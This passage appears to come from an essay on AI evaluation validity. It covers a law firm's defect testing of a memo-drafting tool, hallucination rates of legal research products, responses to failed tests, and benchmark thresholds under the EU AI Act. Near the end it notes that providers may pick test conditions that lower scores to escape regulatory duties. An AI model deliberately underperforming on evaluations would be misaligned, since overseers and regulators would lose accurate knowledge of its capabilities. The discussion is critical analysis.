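Two defects in 200 is a rate of 1%, but the group cannot yet rule out a true rate just above 3%. The test is rather small for this tolerance. If the true rate were 1%, the group would see at most one defect in 200 only about 40% of the time, so the test would usually fail to support an application well within the tolerance. An unresolved result is therefore not evidence that the application is unsafe. The group can test more requests, but it should fix the number beforehand. If it kept adding requests until the bound fell below 3%, it would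 approve bad applications more often than the rule is meant to allow.

The figures also show why the group can't assume that the lawyers will do as well on one kind of request as on the other. With normal search results, review removed 97% of the defects from the memos on termination clauses but only 65% from those on notice periods. Anyone who applied the 97% rate to notice periods would have expected one or two defective memos, but there were 18.

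### Replacing the benchmark inference

The group may have first noticed the application because its underlying model scored well on a legal benchmark. Reynolds argues that the successful test on termination clauses replaces the inference from that score to performance in practice, and does not confirm that the benchmark predicts such performance. The group tested only one application, built on one model with one benchmark score. That score is the same for all 400 requests, so it cannot explain why some memos had defects and others did not.

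To test the benchmark's predictions, the group would have to run several systems with different scores on the same requests and check whether the higher-scoring ones produced fewer defects. The local result would support the group's decision even if the benchmark had never existed, so the benchmark adds nothing to the argument for using the application. The benchmark may still be useful for choosing which products to test.

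The local result is also limited to termination clauses, this version of the application, this database and these review instructions. If the supplier changes the model, the group can keep its list of authorities and its scoring rules, but it needs new evidence about the memos.

A test this thorough is expensive. Reynolds accepts that a smaller firm could instead check some closed files and then run the application alongside its normal work for a while, but this would justify only a more limited and conditional use. Even the full result does not settle whether to adopt the application, because the group also has to weigh the lawyers' time, confidentiality and its professional duties.

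### Legal research tools in 2024

Two large legal publishers made a similar leap in their advertising, inferring the quality of their tools' answers from the fact that the tools searched reliable sources first. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on the trusted content of Westlaw, its legal database.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found no published evidence for the companies' claims and tested three of their tools. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions, registered them before the test, and marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

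| Tool | Dates of the test | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 22 March to 22 April 2024 | 65% | 18% | About 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 22 March to 22 April 2024 | About 20% | 62% | About 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 23 to 27 May 2024 | About 42% | 25% | About 33% |

LexisNexis's promise could be true only in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided. In Reynolds's terms, the outcome changed between the advertisement and the use, because the company promised that the cited document existed, while a lawyer needs it to support the statement.

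Magesh and colleagues classed 62% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers as incomplete, meaning that the tool refused, gave an irrelevant reply, or gave a correct answer without citing sources for its main points. This definition doesn't support Reynolds's reading of the figure as evidence of omitted authorities. An answer that was true but did not fully address the question counted as correct, so the study doesn't show how often the tools overlooked a controlling case, and some of the "accurate" answers may have omitted one.

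A law firm also can't treat these figures as its own error rates. The questions included 22 with false premises and 70 about differences between courts or changes in the law, and a firm's requests may contain a different mix. The rates are per answer, and Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to include a mistake. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool after the test, so the results are evidence only about the tools as they were in spring 2024.

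*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested later AI tools from both companies on a different task, surveying statutes across several jurisdictions. Westlaw AI was 58% accurate and Lexis+ AI 64%. Because the tasks differed, the closeness of Lexis+ AI's score to its 65% in 2024 is not evidence that the tool failed to improve. The answer key also left out relevant laws that the government lawyers who compiled it had overlooked. Accounting for these laws raised the score of a research tool called STARA from 83% to 92%. The commercial tools may have lost marks for the same reason.

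*From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that evaluations of legal AI are published slowly, while the tools change quickly. A firm that doesn't run its own test will therefore often have only out-of-date evidence about a product.

### Five responses to a failed test

When a condition that should not matter affects the score, the evaluator has to change something. Suppose the evaluator adds an irrelevant number, such as how many crates a rival shopkeeper sells, to each of the 400 word problems, and accuracy falls from 86% to 62%.

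| Response | What the evaluator would then say |
|---|---|
| Restrict the claim | The model solves 86% of these problems when every number is needed |
| Average over conditions | The model solves 74% if half the problems contain an irrelevant number |
| Report a profile or the worst case | 86% without irrelevant numbers, 62% with them |
| Repair the test | Accuracy on a corrected set of problems |
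| Redefine the capability | The model can calculate from complete and relevant information |

Restricting the claim is honest and needs no new data. It works well when users can tell whether they are within the tested conditions. A textbook publisher can keep irrelevant numbers out of its exercises, but a pupil who types a question from everyday life may not know which numbers matter. A restriction can also limit the kind of conclusion drawn. For example, Freiesleben and Zezulka keep the claim about how models rank on ImageNet but drop the one about their error rates.

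An average is useful when the user knows how often each condition will occur. If only 10% of pupils' questions contain an irrelevant number, the expected accuracy is 0.9 × 86% + 0.1 × 62%, or 83.6%, not the 74% that equal weights give. An evaluator who doesn't know the mix has to choose the weights, and that choice determines the average. *Position* assumes that the effects of different phrasings cancel out, but that doesn't help here because an irrelevant number mostly lowers scores.

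A profile lets readers choose their own weights, which helps when they have different uses in mind. It also keeps a serious failure visible. An average would let good answers on other points make up for a citation that can't be traced to a source, which the law group would not accept. The worst case suits someone who can't control the conditions or tolerate a failure, such as the company that lets a model pay invoices unchecked.

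The evaluator should repair the test when the test caused the failure. If the sentence about the rival left readers unsure whose income to calculate, the evaluator should rewrite it. ImageNet has a similar fault. It gives each photograph one label, but about 20% of the photographs have several plausible labels, by one estimate that Freiesleben and Zezulka cite. When researchers allowed several labels per photograph, the gaps between models shrank. The evaluator should look for faults in the problems the model got right as well as those it got wrong, because repairing only the failures would raise the score even if the model were no better. Scores from before the repair are not comparable with scores from after it.

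Redefining the capability makes sense if the failed condition tests a different skill. A model that does badly on word problems in Telugu may still be good at maths, so the evaluator can limit the definition to maths in languages the model knows well. Failing on problems that contain irrelevant numbers is different, because most people would say that picking out the relevant facts is part of mathematical reasoning. If the evaluator excludes that skill, "mathematical reasoning" is no longer a fair name for what remains.

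### Choosing the conditions after seeing the results

All of these responses mislead if the evaluator limits the new claim to the cases that happened to pass. Suppose the evaluator hoped to claim 90% accuracy, and the 400 problems cover ten topics, with 40 problems each. The model's true accuracy is 86% on every topic. On any one topic, it has about a 32% chance of getting at least 36 of the 40 right, so about three of the ten topics will reach 90% by luck. If those topics were money, ages and distances, the evaluator could report that the model is 90% accurate on them, but its accuracy on new problems about the same topics would be about 86%.

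The law group faces the same temptation to redefine its target after the test. Of the 200 memos on notice periods, 182 had no defect after review, and someone could probably find a description that fits most of the requests that led to those 182 memos and few of the others. Reynolds allows the group to fall back on a narrower use that it specified before the test, such as letting the application suggest searches for notice-period requests without drafting memos. Reynolds does not allow the group to define a target afterwards around the successful requests.

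This is consistent with the advice of Freiesleben and Zezulka, who tell researchers to narrow an inference in light of the evidence and then validate the narrower inference again. Several other collections of photographs support their claim about rankings on ImageNet, so that claim does not rest only on the results that suggested it. An evaluator who notices that a model does well on problems about money can treat this as a hypothesis and test it on new problems about money.

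### What a report needs to contain

Readers can't tell whether an evaluator chose the conditions fairly unless the evaluator writes them down. Jo and Wilson's Evaluation Card has four entries, which an evaluator of the 400 word problems might complete like this.

| Entry | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What a higher score means | The model solves a larger share of English school word problems, on average |
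| Structure of the tasks | Each problem takes reading, choosing an operation and calculating, and the single score does not separate them |
| Systematic variation | Averaged over five wordings, with the instruction, harness and token limit held fixed |
| Robustness checks | The ranking of models is the same under item response theory as under a plain average |

The third entry shows which assumptions the evaluator tested. If it lists the harness as fixed, the score provides no evidence about other harnesses. The fourth shows whether the conclusion depends on the evaluator's theory of capability.

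Jo and Wilson argue that developers need a theory even when they use benchmarks as quick engineering aids, because a quick comparison still assumes that some variation is noise, and other people often reuse the score for bigger claims. One objection is that a benchmark only has to predict results in real use. Jo and Wilson agree that these results matter most, but think a clear account of capability would help explain what a benchmark does and does not predict. The objection seems largely right for the law group, which can measure defects directly. The card is more useful when a score will reach readers who cannot run their own tests.

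A completed card does not let anyone check the calculations, or reanalyse the results for another use. For that, Reynolds asks developers to keep:

- the answer and score for each item, including repeated runs;
- the prompts, tools and settings;
- the scoring decisions;
- the exact version of the model;
- the results of any deliberate changes to the test.

A publisher that sees only the total of 344 right answers can't tell whether the 56 failures were mostly on the kind of problem its pupils ask about. Releasing all the test items could let later models train on them, and a firm's files may be confidential. A developer could instead give independent auditors controlled access.

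Before evaluators see the final results, Reynolds also wants them to write down a claim that the results could contradict, the differences most likely to undermine it, what would support or defeat it, and which later changes would require a new test. The developer and the firm have to share this work, because the developer can't observe how the firm's lawyers review memos and the firm can't see what the developer changed in the model. A complete record doesn't make the claim sound, since the reference answers may still be poor.

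### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

When a law refers to benchmarks, these questions become legal ones. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) advises policymakers to ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. The EU's AI Act shows how hard it can be to tell whether they match.

The Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with suitable technical tools and methods, "including indicators and benchmarks", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if the computation used to train it exceeded 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The article names no benchmark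 and sets no pass mark, but it requires the Commission to update the thresholds and add to the benchmarks when technical progress makes this necessary.

Computation is a criterion, since a provider can count it, while high-impact capability is a construct. The presumption linking them depends on its own invariance assumption, that the same amount of computation means roughly the same capability whatever the training method. The law's drafters did not expect this assumption to hold for long, since the article gives better algorithms as a reason for changing the threshold.

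The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Classifying a model by benchmark therefore means comparing it with other models, which is fair only if the test works the same way for all of them. The standard also rises as the best models improve, so a benchmark on which every leading model scores near 100% can't show which of them match the most advanced.

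The recital also says that benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality", of a model's capabilities and of the associated systemic risk. These are three separate inferences, and each needs its own evidence. The inference to generality may not hold as new kinds of models appear. Reynolds reports David Krakauer's preliminary 2026 analysis of four benchmarks, in which a single dimension accounted for 92% of the variation between models in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once models that reason at length appeared. The inference to risk depends on more than the model. The recital lets regulators consider how many people a model may affect and which tools it can use, and a benchmark score measures neither.

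If a rule used a numerical pass mark, the test conditions could determine whether a model scored above or below it. If the Commission set the mark at 80% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra would be below it with the Standard harness (62.7%) and above it with the Provider Adapter (99.9%). The rule would therefore have to specify the harness, the reasoning effort and the token limit. But a rule that specified a weak harness could miss models that do much more with a better one.

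Providers would also have a reason to choose conditions that lower their scores. High scores help sell a model, but here a high score would bring extra duties. According to EY (2025), a provider can also argue that its model has high capabilities but poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics, and the Commission then judges whether the arguments are good enough. If a provider argued that human reviewers catch the model's dangerous mistakes, the Commission would need to know which mistakes the reviewers had looked for and whether they had checked this model's output or another's.
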